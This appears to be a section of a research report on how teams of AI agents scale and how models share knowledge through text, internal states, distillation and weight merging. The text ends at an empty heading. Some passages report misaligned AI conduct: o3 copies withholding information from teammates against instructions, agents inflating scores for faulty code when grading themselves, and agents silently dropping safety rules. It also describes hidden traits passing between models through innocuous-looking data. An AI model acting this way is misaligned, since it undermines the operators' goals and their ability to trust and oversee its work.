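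Trammell expects AI systems to be much easier to coordinate than people, because copies can share contexts, code and experimental records without years of education. He predicts that replacing human researchers with machines could cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But that number would still have a limit, and a population of copies that kept doubling would reach it. Raising the limit again would take more research, which would face the same constraints.

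The jump could be larger than Trammell suggests if copies learned to exchange internal states directly or to update their weights from each other's work. Much of the coordination problem might then disappear, and the time experiments take would become the main limit. Trammell's ceiling also applies only to gains from having more researchers. AI could speed up research without adding any, for example if each copy became better at choosing which experiments to run.

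He gives no estimate of where the ceiling is and says hardly anyone has studied it. Researchers could look for it by examining past improvements to a training method. If each improvement would have worked without the others, separate teams could have found them at the same time. If the improvements worked only in combination, they probably had to be found in order.

Trammell also proposes a direct test, in which researchers give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same short period to work on it. Keeping the problem fixed and the period short would help separate the difficulty of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and how far that size rises with better coordination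 tools.

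## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Trammell expects that, beyond some team size, most additional copies would have nothing useful to do. Several groups have measured how the performance of teams of AI agents changes as the teams grow, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments two agents do worse than one, while in another a thousand agents do better than a hundred. Much of the conflict arises because the experimenters kept different things equal when they compared team sizes.

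### Equal computing or equal time

The battery company could test whether 128 agents design better cells than one in two ways. In a *fixed-compute* experiment, it would give the team and the single agent the same total amount of computing, so each team member would get 1/128 of the single agent's budget. This tests whether dividing a budget among several agents works better than giving it all to one. In a *fixed-time* experiment, it would give both of them six hours, and the team would use about 128 times as much computing. This tests how much more an operator can get done before a deadline by paying for more agents.

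With the same level of coordination, a team of agents can outperform a single agent when both have the same amount of time, but do worse when both have the same amount of computing. If the parallelization exponent λ is 0.4, 128 agents make progress about 7 times as fast as one agent, so in six hours the team gets about 7 times as far. With equal computing, the team has to stop after 1/128 of the single agent's running time, and it gets only about 5 percent as far.

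Fixing compute is therefore a harder test for teams than fixing time. When compute is fixed, a team that lost nothing to coordination would only tie with a single agent, unless teamwork had some other advantage, such as agents catching each other's mistakes. When time is fixed, the larger team does better whenever λ is above zero, no matter how much work it wastes. Some studies fix neither compute nor time, and one makes the task bigger as the team grows.

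### Splitting the data among agents

For *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 computing problems and divided each problem's data equally among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents. Each agent could see only its own share, so the agents had to communicate through direct messages, broadcasts to everyone or shared files. All the agents in a run were copies of the same open-weight model, either DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-Next-80B. The experiment covered every combination of problem, team size, model and communication method, in 1,620 runs.

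One of the problems is to compute a *prefix sum*, which replaces each number in a list with the total up to that point. For example, three agents might hold nine numbers between them:

| Agent | Its numbers | Its own running totals | Sum of everything before | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1, 4 | 3, 4, 8 | 0 | 3, 4, 8 |
| Second | 1, 5, 9 | 1, 6, 15 | 8 | 9, 14, 23 |
| Third | 2, 6, 5 | 2, 8, 13 | 23 | 25, 31, 36 |

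Each agent can work out the running totals for its own numbers alone, and then needs only the sum of all the numbers before them. The first agent sends its total, 8, to the second, which adds its own total and sends 23 to the third. Twenty agents need only 19 messages this way, but each message takes one round to arrive, so the last agent waits 19 rounds. If every agent instead broadcasts its own total in the first round, all of them can finish in the second, though they have more to read. With either method, an early agent's mistake makes every later agent's answer wrong.

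On average, 69 percent of DeepSeek agents submitted the right answer to this problem. When 20 of them worked on it, they mostly wrote to their neighbors, as the task requires, but they also sent many unnecessary messages to other agents. DeepSeek agents did better at finding the largest number in the whole data set (93 percent), where each agent reports only one number, and worse at sorting (24 percent), where each agent has to produce the complete sorted list.

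To test whether teams failed because they coordinated poorly or because the problems were hard, Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent. With GPT-OSS-120B, pairs succeeded 15 percent less often than the single agent on the easiest group of tasks, 31 percent less often on the middle group, and 49 percent less often on the hardest group, where any agent's answer may depend on any other agent's data. With 50 agents, the success rate on the hardest tasks fell to zero.

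Coordination explains only part of that drop to zero. Each agent's share of the data stayed the same size, so 50 agents faced a much bigger problem than two did. A single agent solved 80 percent of the hardest tasks when given two shares of data. With 50 shares it solved only 27 percent, though that was still far more than the team of 50, which solved none.

The agents used little of their available context, with DeepSeek agents averaging 7.5 percent and the others less than 3 percent. Liu and colleagues examined the logs of about 300 runs, roughly half of which had failed, and often found several faults in the same run. In 112 runs, agents answered before they had heard from enough of the others. In 90 runs, agents submitted conflicting answers. In 86 runs, an agent had received all the data but miscalculated the answer, in one case submitting 619 instead of 620.

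These 86 runs are the clearest evidence that agents can have the information they need and still fail. But the agents had no tool for running code, so they had to do all their arithmetic in text. Computing a checksum takes as little communication as finding the largest number, but it requires an exact calculation over every item, and DeepSeek agents succeeded at it only 6 percent of the time. Some of the failures to combine information were probably arithmetic errors that a one-line program would have prevented. The single agent couldn't run code either, but in a team one agent's mistake can make the others' answers wrong too.

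By Brooks's count, a hundred agents have 4,950 possible links between pairs. DeepSeek agents in teams of that size sent only enough messages to contact about a seventh of their colleagues once each. Sometimes one agent became an informal leader and collected everyone's data. Teams with such a leader did worse on the hardest tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data the leader had to process.

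### Dividing a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, including web research, programming and financial analysis. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all with the same total computing, tools and instructions. In an *independent* team, the agents work alone and the system merges their results. In a *centralized* team, a coordinator assigns and checks the work. Members of a *decentralized* team talk to each other directly, and a *hybrid* team has both a coordinator and direct conversation.

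Centralized teams did 80.8 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis, and decentralized teams did 9.2 percent better than a single agent at browsing the web. On a planning game, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent, and independent teams did worst. These are relative changes, so if a single agent solved 30 percent of the tasks, an 80.8 percent improvement would raise that to 54 percent, and a 70 percent decline would lower it to 9 percent.

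The difference makes sense because the financial work is easier to divide. One agent can study a company's debts while another studies its sales, and a coordinator needs only their conclusions. In a planning game, each move changes which moves are possible next, so each agent needs a record of the earlier moves. A single agent has that whole history in its context, but a team has to compress it into messages, and writing and reading them uses part of the fixed budget.

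Having a coordinator check agents' work also limits the spread of errors. By Kim and colleagues' measure, independent teams amplified the errors in agents' individual steps 17.2 times, because nothing stopped a mistake from reaching the final answer. Centralized teams amplified them 4.4 times, since the coordinator caught some mistakes before combining the results. However, the coordinator uses computing that could have gone to another worker.

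Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. These tasks leave less room for improvement, and the team still has to spend effort coordinating. If this pattern holds, teams will become less useful on today's tasks as models improve, and operators will have more reason to use teams on tasks that a single agent still usually fails.

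The 45 percent figure is only a rough guide. It comes from a statistical model that predicts performance from features of the task and the team. When Kim and colleagues tested the model on data they had not used to fit it, it accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in performance (R² = 0.373). It was better at choosing among the five arrangements, and picked the best one in 87 percent of new cases.

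### Six hours with up to 1,024 agents

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) held time fixed and let computing grow with the size of the team. The agents had six hours to rebuild a piece of software without internet access or its source code, though they could run the original program and observe what it did. Hidden tests then measured how much of the program's behavior they had reproduced. All the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, which makes this the most current of the experiments here.

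The agents chose their own tasks. Each agent looked for a part that was still missing, announced on a shared board that it would build it, compared its version with the original program, and merged it into the common code. It also posted short notes about what it had learned, including approaches that had failed. All the agents received the same instructions apart from their ID numbers.

On the five programs that were hardest for earlier models, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.31 percent with 1 agent to 20.68 with 8, 26.52 with 32, and 28.78 with 128. The seven doublings from 1 to 128 agents added an average of about 1.35 percentage points each. The gains were uneven, at about 0.5 points per doubling up to 8 agents, 2.9 from 8 to 32, and 1.1 from 32 to 128. With only five programs and no repeated runs, some of this unevenness may be chance.

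On one of the five, the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 33.89 percent with 1 agent to 50.94 percent with 128, an average of 2.4 points per doubling. Zhan and colleagues then ran 1,024 agents on it and reached 55.06 percent, an average of about 1.4 points for each of the three additional doublings.

These gains took much more labour. Zhan and colleagues don't report how many tokens the agents used, but they say when each agent started, which gives the total working time. The single agent worked for 6 hours, the 128 agents for about 700 agent-hours, and the 1,024 agents for about 4,800. On pandoc, the last 4 points therefore took about six times as much additional labour as the first 17. A single agent would need 29 days to work 700 hours. Nobody tested how far it would get in that time, so the experiment doesn't show whether 128 agents make better use of the same labour than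 one does.

The time teams took to reach a given score gives a rough estimate of λ. On pandoc, 8 agents first passed 30 percent of the tests at the 90-minute check, and 128 agents did so at the 30-minute check. If 16 times as many agents were three times as fast, λ would be about 0.4, at the low end of the values forecasters use. The true figure could be quite different, because the checks were half an hour apart and the agents started one by one. Fewer than half of the 128 had been working for more than a few minutes when the larger team passed 30 percent.

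The larger teams also developed some habits of human organizations. With 32 agents, several approved a contribution, then withdrew their approval when another agent found a case where it failed. With 128 agents, agents chose reviewers with relevant experience, and two of them worked out a code-merging procedure that others later adopted. With 1,024 agents, several specialized in merging other agents' work. An agent with finished code would ask a few of them to merge it, choose the first to accept, and cancel its other requests. These examples come from records of the runs, and Zhan and colleagues did not test how much any of the habits contributed to the score.

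The agents did well without a coordinator, even though Kim and colleagues found that uncoordinated teams let errors through. One likely reason is that every agent could compare its work with the original program before merging it. The task also suits a large team, because a document converter has to handle many formats and an agent can work on one without knowing much about the others. Unlike the agents in *SILO-BENCH*, these agents all began with access to the same source of information, and their knowledge diverged only as they worked.

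A lone agent rarely kept working for six hours, so Zhan and colleagues had to prompt it to look for more to do. They gave idle team members a similar prompt. An agent that has run out of ideas might do better if it started again with an empty context, so some of the larger teams' advantage may have come from having many fresh starts.

### Both comparisons in one system

One study lets us compare the same system under both conditions. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Meta built for machine-learning competitions. Each worker is an agent with its own graphics chip (GPU) for experiments. A central program gives each worker one or two earlier solutions to improve, scores the result, and stores it for other workers to build on. The workers never send each other messages. The system's score is the average percentage of human competitors it would have beaten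 across 30 past competitions.

With Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, one worker scored 56.8 after 24 hours, four scored 71.2 and eight scored 71.8, so going from four workers to eight added almost nothing. Eight workers use as many GPU-hours in 3 hours as one worker uses in 24. At that equal total of 24 GPU-hours, eight workers scored 59.9, slightly ahead of the single worker's 56.8, though the margins of error are larger than the difference. Their lead grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours. Early on, the eight workers had been slightly behind, probably because they spent their first hours building up a varied set of solutions.

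Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8 workers over 72 hours. For *N* workers and *t* hours, the score is

*P* = 100 × *g* / (*g* + 1), where *g* = 0.973 × log(2.631*t* + 1) × log(4.854*N* + 1)

with logarithms to base 10. The formula gives the following scores when every worker has 24 hours, and when the workers have to share 24 GPU-hours.

| Workers | Score when each works for 24 hours | Score when all share 24 GPU-hours |
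|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 57 |
| 2 | 64 | 60 |
| 4 | 70 | 61 |
| 8 | 74 | 60 |
| 24 | 78 | 53 |

As workers are added, the same system's results rise steadily when time is fixed, but rise and then fall when the workers share a budget. The last row goes beyond the eight workers that Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested, and the differences among 2, 4 and 8 workers with a shared budget are too small to identify a best team size. For fixed time, they chose a formula that always rises toward 100 as workers are added, so it cannot represent any harm from extra workers.

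Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tested eight workers who shared nothing and started from scratch on every attempt. This group improved quickly for a few hours and then leveled off at about 65, close to what one worker reached after 72 hours by building on earlier solutions. Eight workers who shared their solutions reached 76. The researchers conclude that working in parallel without sharing wastes most of the additional chips. But the isolated workers couldn't build on their own earlier attempts either, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from learning from others and how much from remembering one's own work.

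### When more agents give worse answers

Extra workers with the same amount of time at worst added nothing in *AIRA2*, but adding agents sometimes made results worse in Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*. One to eight agents took turns discussing an exam question for three rounds, each reading everything written so far, and the first agent then gave the final answer. Neither computing nor time was fixed, and the amount of reading grew faster than the number of agents. Four agents make 12 contributions and read earlier ones 66 times in total, while eight make 24 and read earlier ones 276 times.

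Li and colleagues found that adding agents can make a team less accurate even when the team uses more computing in total, so a smaller budget for each member can't be the reason. Teams of the smallest models they tested, versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion weights, became less accurate with every added agent. Versions with 70 or 72 billion weights often did best with a few agents and worse with more. In abstract algebra, for example, the larger Qwen2.5 scored 60.78 percent with two agents, 72.55 with four and 64.71 with eight. Longer contexts alone don't explain the decline either, because the researchers padded the discussions to the same length with filler text.

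However, these percentages come from 17 questions, each asked three times. They correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, so the decline from four agents to eight is only four answers and could easily be chance. The results for the small models are more convincing because the decline was consistent. Multiple-choice questions also give a team little work to divide, so although a second agent can catch a mistake, an eighth mostly adds another opinion to read.

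Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for Brooks's law in teams of 1 to 32 agents building web applications with the model Kimi K2. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. They call eight the most efficient size, but this is misleading because total token use rose throughout the experiment. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens and eight agents use 50,000 each, the average halves while the total quadruples. They did not measure how the quality of the applications changed with team size, so their results suggest that larger teams use more tokens, but not that they achieve less.

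A separate test with a different model organized agents under a coordinator, following Brooks's advice to build a project around a few specialized roles. These teams completed 84 percent of the required functions, compared with 51 percent for an existing system called MetaGPT, but they used four times as many tokens. They led Claude Code, a coding agent that used about as many tokens as they did, by 86 percent to 82. As in the fixed-compute experiments, it is hard to tell whether better organization or a bigger budget improved the results unless the systems being compared have equal budgets.

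### Whether stronger models coordinate better

Better models might not have these problems. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game designed to make cooperating easy. Ten copies of one model each begin with different pieces of information. Each copy always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces. A public list shows who holds what, and copies can send information for free. The copies are instructed to maximize the whole group's revenue. A simple program that requests every missing piece, grants every request and submits each task as soon as it is finished completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

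None of the eight models, most of them from 2025, matched the program. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 78.9 percent as many tasks as the program did, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 64.7 percent, and OpenAI's o3 completed only 16.9 percent, even though the weaker o3-mini reached 50.4 percent. A public ranking of the models' general ability explained almost none of these differences (R² = 0.025), but an experiment with only eight models could have missed a moderate relationship.

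To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system granted all requests automatically, o3 reached 94.9 percent, so it understood how to ask for information and complete tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15.2 percent. In 39 percent of its private reasoning notes, o3 planned to withhold information or use it to bargain. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did this. When Yadav and colleagues gave the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information it shared, o3 completed almost three times as many tasks.

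Withholding doesn't explain every low score. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered nearly 95 percent of requests, but its output fell from 50.4 to 17.2 percent when the system made the requests automatically. Perhaps it couldn't keep up with so many requests. Still, o3's behavior directly contradicts Patel's expectation that copies of one mind would all pursue the company's interests. Its copies bargained with each other even though they had the same weights and the same instructions to help the group.

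The other experiments give no simple answer either. The small models in Li and colleagues' study couldn't benefit from teamwork, while the larger ones sometimes could, which suggests that a model needs some minimum ability to benefit. In *SILO-BENCH*, DeepSeek agents succeeded more than four times as often as Qwen3 agents, but this partly reflects how well each model does the calculations. In *AIRA2*, replacing Gemini 3.0 with the stronger Gemini 3.1 raised eight workers' score after 24 hours from 71.8 to 81.5. Hambardzumyan and colleagues could predict the larger team's results without changing the number in their formula that sets the effect of team size. The Gemini 3.1 workers were individually better but gained about as much from each other as the Gemini 3.0 workers had. *AIRA2* barely tests cooperation, though, because a program decides what the workers share.

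*Agensh* shows that a recent model can keep a very large team productive. Zhan and colleagues did not run an older model in the same way, so we can't tell how much of the team's success came from better cooperation, the shared board, or a task that divides easily. Most of the failures in these experiments involved models from 2024 and 2025, and some of those results may already be out of date.

### Divided information without human biology

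Copies of one model perform worse when the information they need is spread among them, even though they don't retire or differ in education or native language. The cleanest evidence comes from *SILO-BENCH*, where the same model with the same data did worse once the data was split between two copies. Divided information can therefore slow down a group that has no human biological limits.

Much of the loss was avoidable. The simple program in Yadav and colleagues' game worked with the same divided information as the models, but lost little more than a round of waiting on each task. Ordinary software can likewise compute a prefix sum across many machines without any of them answering too early. The losses in these experiments reflect both the need to pass information on and the agents' skill at asking, sharing, checking and knowing when to stop. Training could improve that skill, so forecasters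 cannot assume that the loss of 15 to 49 percent for pairs, measured with GPT-OSS-120B on these tasks, will hold for future systems.

The simple program always had information on who needed what, which researchers rarely have. The agents in *Agensh* didn't have it either, and had to decide for themselves what was worth posting on the shared board. Notes were limited to 100 characters, or 300 for a summary of finished work, but agents could attach more detail. An agent that read the board saw at most the latest 2,000 notes, or about two per agent in a team of 1,024. To find anything older, it had to think of the right keyword to search for.

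Research also takes longer than any of these tasks, which lasted three days at most. A longer project might favor large teams more, because agents would have time to benefit from the roles and procedures they had set up, or less, if each stage depended on months of tests. Companies have given teams of agents longer projects, but they have rarely had a single agent do the same work for comparison.

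Finally, every task came with a reliable way to score the result. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the effect of removing it by having agents evaluate their own solutions, and the agents sometimes gave high scores to lucky results and faulty code. Under self-evaluation, eight workers scored 56.8 after 24 hours, the same as a single worker with reliable scoring, and did not improve over the next two days. A battery company that can't quickly tell which of its agents' designs are good might therefore gain much less from adding agents than these experiments suggest.

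## Experiments on knowledge transfer and memory in AI systems

Most of the agents in these team experiments could only pass on what they had learned as text or code, and many of their failures came from messages that arrived late or left something out. AI systems can also share knowledge in ways that people can't. One model can send its internal numbers to another, train the other model on its outputs, or change the other model's weights.

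| Channel | What moves | What has to match | What the receiver misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and shared files | Words, code and data | A common language | Anything the sender didn't write down |
| Internal states | Numbers that a model computes while it reads and reasons | The weights, unless a translator links the two models | Detail that the translator drops |
| Distillation | Many examples of a teacher's output | Little for ordinary skills, the starting model for some hidden traits | Whatever the examples don't reveal |
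| Weight changes | Adjustments to some or all weights | The design and usually the starting weights | Skills whose adjustments conflict |

Exchanging text has the fewest requirements. Any two models that read English can do it, even if rival companies built them, and people can check the messages. But the sender has to know what the receiver needs, which was also a problem for the British laser laboratories.

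### Sending internal states instead of text

A language model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, which represents the token in its context. It also stores numbers from every layer of the network in a *KV cache* so that it doesn't have to process earlier tokens again. This cache is the working memory that takes up about 20 gigabytes for a long context. When the model writes a message, it uses its hidden states to choose one token at a time, and the message doesn't show which other tokens were nearly as likely. Latent communication sends the receiver the hidden states or the cache instead of a written message.

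*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen such methods, estimates that a token carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state can hold more than 40,000. Like Hinton's trillion bits, the second figure measures only storage capacity. A model computes its cache from its weights and the text in its context, so a copy with the same weights can rebuild the cache from the same text. Sending the cache saves the copy that computation, but it gives the copy more information only if the message sent instead would have left some of that text out.

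Copies of a model can still save a lot of time and tokens by passing each other their internal state instead of text. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, had four copies of an open-weight model tackle each question as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Only the solver wrote text. The other three each fed their last hidden state back in as the next input, for up to 80 steps, and then passed their whole cache to the next copy. Over nine tests of mathematics, science, common sense and programming, the system, LatentMAS, scored 2.8 percent higher on average than the same team using text. It also ran about four times as fast and produced 71 percent fewer tokens. When three specialists reported to a summarizer instead, LatentMAS scored 4.6 percent higher than the text version.

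The gains in accuracy were uneven. One model did 5.4 points better on a programming test, and another did 1.6 points worse on school mathematics. A 3.4-point gain on a 2024 mathematics competition is one more correct answer out of 30. Much of the speedup came from replacing thousands of tokens of written reasoning with a few dozen unwritten steps, which a single agent could also do without communicating.

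A model's cache must be converted before a different model can use it. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert one model's cache into additions to another's, without changing either model's weights. The receiving model's accuracy was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than when the other model wrote it a short analysis, and the pair finished 2.5 times as fast on average. In one pairing, writing the analysis took 1.3 seconds and combining the caches took 0.09 seconds.

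The second model's knowledge may explain only part of that gain. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two copies of one model, which had the same knowledge. Accuracy averaged 46.4 percent over four tests, compared with 48.0 percent when the sender was a different model and 41.5 percent when they only trained the receiver on the same data. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require a sender with different knowledge.

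Other researchers have passed on hidden states rather than whole caches. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) paused one model partway through its computation, combined its hidden state with another model's, and let it continue. They reported improvements of up to 27 percent over communicating in text, using less than a quarter of the computing. Models with hidden states of different lengths can't combine them directly, and *From Recursion to Convolution* (2026) calls for a learned mapping between such models. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids training by calculating a rotation that lines up the sender's final states with the receiver's inputs. It came first or tied for first in 22 of 26 combinations of model and task.

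Even states of the same length can be incompatible, because further training can change what the numbers stand for. Liu warns that a cache also records each token's position, which may be wrong in the receiver's context. Most methods avoid these problems by using identical copies. *The Last Mile to the Real World* (2026) describes one such system that scored 61.3 percent on a test using caches and 51.6 percent using text.

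### Whether the receiver uses the message

A higher score doesn't prove that the receiver learned anything from the sender. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested for this by replacing the sender's cache with one containing irrelevant facts in the same format. They gave one copy of a model four facts, each linking a made-up name to a made-up code word, and asked a second copy which name went with a certain word. An 8-billion-parameter model answered all 1,500 questions correctly with the right cache but only about a quarter with the irrelevant one, as it would by guessing among four names.

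Cheng and colleagues then ran LatentMAS on ordinary test questions, which the receiver could also solve alone, and gave the receiver the cache from a different question. In all seven tests with the Qwen3 models, the swap made so little difference that they could rule out an effect as large as the 2.8 percent that Zou and colleagues had reported. On medical questions, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but swapping it lowered the score by only 0.4. The receiver apparently needed some well-formed cache to work properly, but hardly used its contents.

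The translator from *Cache-to-Cache* failed the test that used invented facts. The receiver got about 23 percent right whether it had the correct cache or one from another example. Perhaps the translator didn't learn to transfer arbitrary names because it was trained on general questions. A third system, KVComm, which sends the cache from only some layers, reached about 32 percent with the right cache and 23 percent with the wrong one. Cheng and colleagues tested one released version of each system, and they don't claim that the gains Fu and colleagues reported are false.

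Identical copies can pass on a private fact, such as the battery company's contaminated electrolyte, in a cache, but a sentence of text would work as well. When Cheng and colleagues put the invented facts into the receiver's instructions as text, the 8-billion-weight model again answered every question correctly. Latent communication has a clearer advantage when the sender has processed a lot of material and can't predict which part will matter.

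Even then, the size of the cache can cancel the saving. Liu gives a condition for when sending it is faster than sending text:

time saved on writing and reading > setup time + size/bandwidth + time to translate + time to insert

A cache of 20 gigabytes takes 160 seconds to send over a one-gigabit connection. The 128,000 tokens it was computed from take up about half a megabyte as text, which arrives almost at once. If the receiver needs 30 seconds to read them, sending the text is much faster. Over a ten-gigabit connection the cache takes 16 seconds and may be the better choice, and between neighbouring chips in a datacenter it takes far less time.

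None of these experiments shows latent communication working on long research tasks or in a frontier product. They used open-weight models of at most 14 billion weights and mostly short questions. Fu and colleagues also tested inputs of more than 8,000 tokens, where caches beat text by 5 points, but reading a long document is different from working on a project for days.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a possible exception. When a conversation grows too long, OpenAI's servers can replace it with a shorter encrypted item. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, wrote that this item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. But *Context Compaction Showdown* (2026) reports that someone who reverse-engineered the process found prompts much like those Codex uses for ordinary written summaries, so the item may be encrypted text.

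### Learning from another model's outputs

Unlike latent communication, distillation is common in released models. It trains a *student* model to imitate the outputs of a *teacher* model, which can differ from the student in size and design. After training, the student has the skill in its own weights and doesn't need to read the teacher's messages.

An AI model can learn from another model's outputs about things missing from its own training examples. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a student model to recognize handwritten digits from a teacher model's probabilities, leaving out every picture of a 3. The student still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test after the researchers corrected its tendency to underestimate how common 3s are. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's estimates of how much each 2 or 8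 resembled one.

AI models can also learn from another model's written reasoning. In 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its reasoning model R1. A model with 32 billion weights trained this way solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same base model solved only 47.0 percent after learning by trial and error, as R1 had. Training on the examples let the smaller model learn ways of reasoning that R1 had already found to work, instead of having to discover them itself.

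The student still learns only from what the examples show. If none of them involves a failed battery, the student may never learn the teacher's skill at diagnosing one, and the operator might not notice. Distillation also takes many examples and a round of training, so it is better suited to skills that many copies will reuse than to a new discovery.

Some traits pass only between models that started from the same model. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on the numbers, a student that started from the same model also came to prefer owls, although no list mentioned them. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student started from different models. Training on the numbers can therefore move a student's weights toward the teacher's when both share a starting model.

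### Combining changes to the weights

An operator can also combine the weights directly instead of using examples, as Hinton proposes. Companies already do this while training a large model, but averaging the chips' adjustments after every step requires very fast connections. If a model has 10 billion weights and each adjustment takes up one byte, each machine has to send 10 gigabytes per step, which takes 80 seconds on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the computation for each step takes 20 seconds, distant machines would spend four fifths of their time waiting.

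Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced the waiting in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each worker trains its own copy for hundreds of steps, and only then do the workers combine their changes:

new shared weights = old shared weights + step size × average change

The full rule also carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds. All the workers then continue from the new shared weights. When eight workers exchanged changes every 500 steps, the resulting language model did as well as one whose workers exchanged them at every step. In the example above, the workers would spend less than 1 percent of the time waiting.

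In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a larger model, INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion weights, on machines spread over three continents. Distance between machines is therefore much less of an obstacle to pooling what copies learn than it once seemed. But these machines all had the same task, predicting the next token, and drew on similar data, whereas a thousand research agents would each learn about a different problem.

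Experiments with *merging* show what happens when the tasks differ. Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, trained copies of one image model on separate tasks, subtracted the original weights from each, and added the differences together:

merged weights = original weights + *s* × (change for task 1 + change for task 2 + …)

The number *s* sets how strongly to apply the changes. A model merged from two specialists kept about 99 percent of their accuracy on average. With eight specialists, the best merged model kept about 91 percent. The later specialists' skills had begun to interfere with the others'.

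Merging models trained on different skills causes interference because the skills share weights. If training on chemistry raises a weight by 0.4 and training on programming lowers it by 0.4, adding the changes cancels both. *TIES-Merging* (2023) reduces the problem by discarding small changes, choosing the dominant direction for each weight, and averaging only the changes in that direction. Changes in the opposite direction are still lost, even if a skill relied on them.

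Models are harder to merge when they were trained from different starting weights. Two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them mixes unrelated units. Researchers have reordered the units to match in some fairly small networks, but the models being merged have usually been trained from a common model. This kind of merging already has commercial uses. Cohere built its 2025 model Command A partly by merging specialist models that separate teams had trained.

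### How AI systems lose what they have learned

New training can cause the same kind of interference within a single model. It changes weights that also hold older knowledge, so the model can lose abilities that the new material doesn't cover. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and it is a major reason companies seldom let a model's weights change while people use it.

Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured how much a small model forgets when it learns new facts. After training it on the facts, they tested it on general questions it had answered before. Its score fell by 89 percent when they trained all its weights, and by 71 percent when they trained only a small set of added weights. They then gave the model a large table of memory slots and updated only the slots that the new facts used unusually heavily. The model learned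 the new facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by 11 percent.

How much a model forgets when it learns a new task also depends on the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that imitate supplied answers with models that practise on their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. For the same improvement on a new task, practice erased less of what the models could already do. Models forgot more when training moved their answers on the new task further from their original ones, and practice tends to find a solution close to what the model already does.

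Some products learn from use in a limited way. In 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how several times a day it retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, based on whether people had accepted earlier suggestions. The model makes hundreds of millions of suggestions a day, and programmers accept or reject each one within seconds. A research agent may get only one clear result in a month. It would also have to choose which experiences should change it permanently, and keep its old skills through thousands of such changes. Nobody has publicly shown a frontier model doing this.

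Agents therefore depend on their contexts and on notes, and they can lose knowledge there as well. When a context fills up, the software usually has a model summarize the work and then continues from the summary. *Addressable Recall Compaction* (2026) describes both of Codex's methods for doing this as lossy. A summary might record that a cell failed but omit its electrolyte's batch number, which turns out a week later to explain the failure. Shortening an agent's instructions is also risky. *Control Under Compression* (2026), an account of the CompressAgent study, reports that agents with badly compressed instructions failed to call their tools or silently dropped safety rules.

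When a model repeatedly rewrites its notes, a single rewrite can destroy useful ones. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that kept a file of lessons and had a model rewrite the whole file after each task. The file had grown to 18,282 tokens when one rewrite shrank it to 122. The system's accuracy dropped from 66.7 to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it achieved with no notes. The paper's own method adds and corrects separate entries and leaves the rest unchanged. On tests of agents, it did 10.6 percent better on average than strong alternatives.

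An agent can also save everything word for word outside its context and look up what it needs. *Addressable Recall Compaction* reports a proof that exact recall of any observation requires storage that grows in proportion to the system's history. This is practical, since a billion tokens of text take up about 4 gigabytes. Retrieval is harder, because the agent has to recognize that an old observation might matter before it will search for it.

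When a session ends, the agent loses whatever it did not save. Good notes let the next session start from earlier findings, but the agent has to read them each time, and they take up room in its context. Notes can supply many facts, but a chemist with thirty years of experience can notice that a reading looks odd without consulting a list, and an agent would probably need changes to its weights to gain that kind of skill.

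### Researcher agents that share their experience

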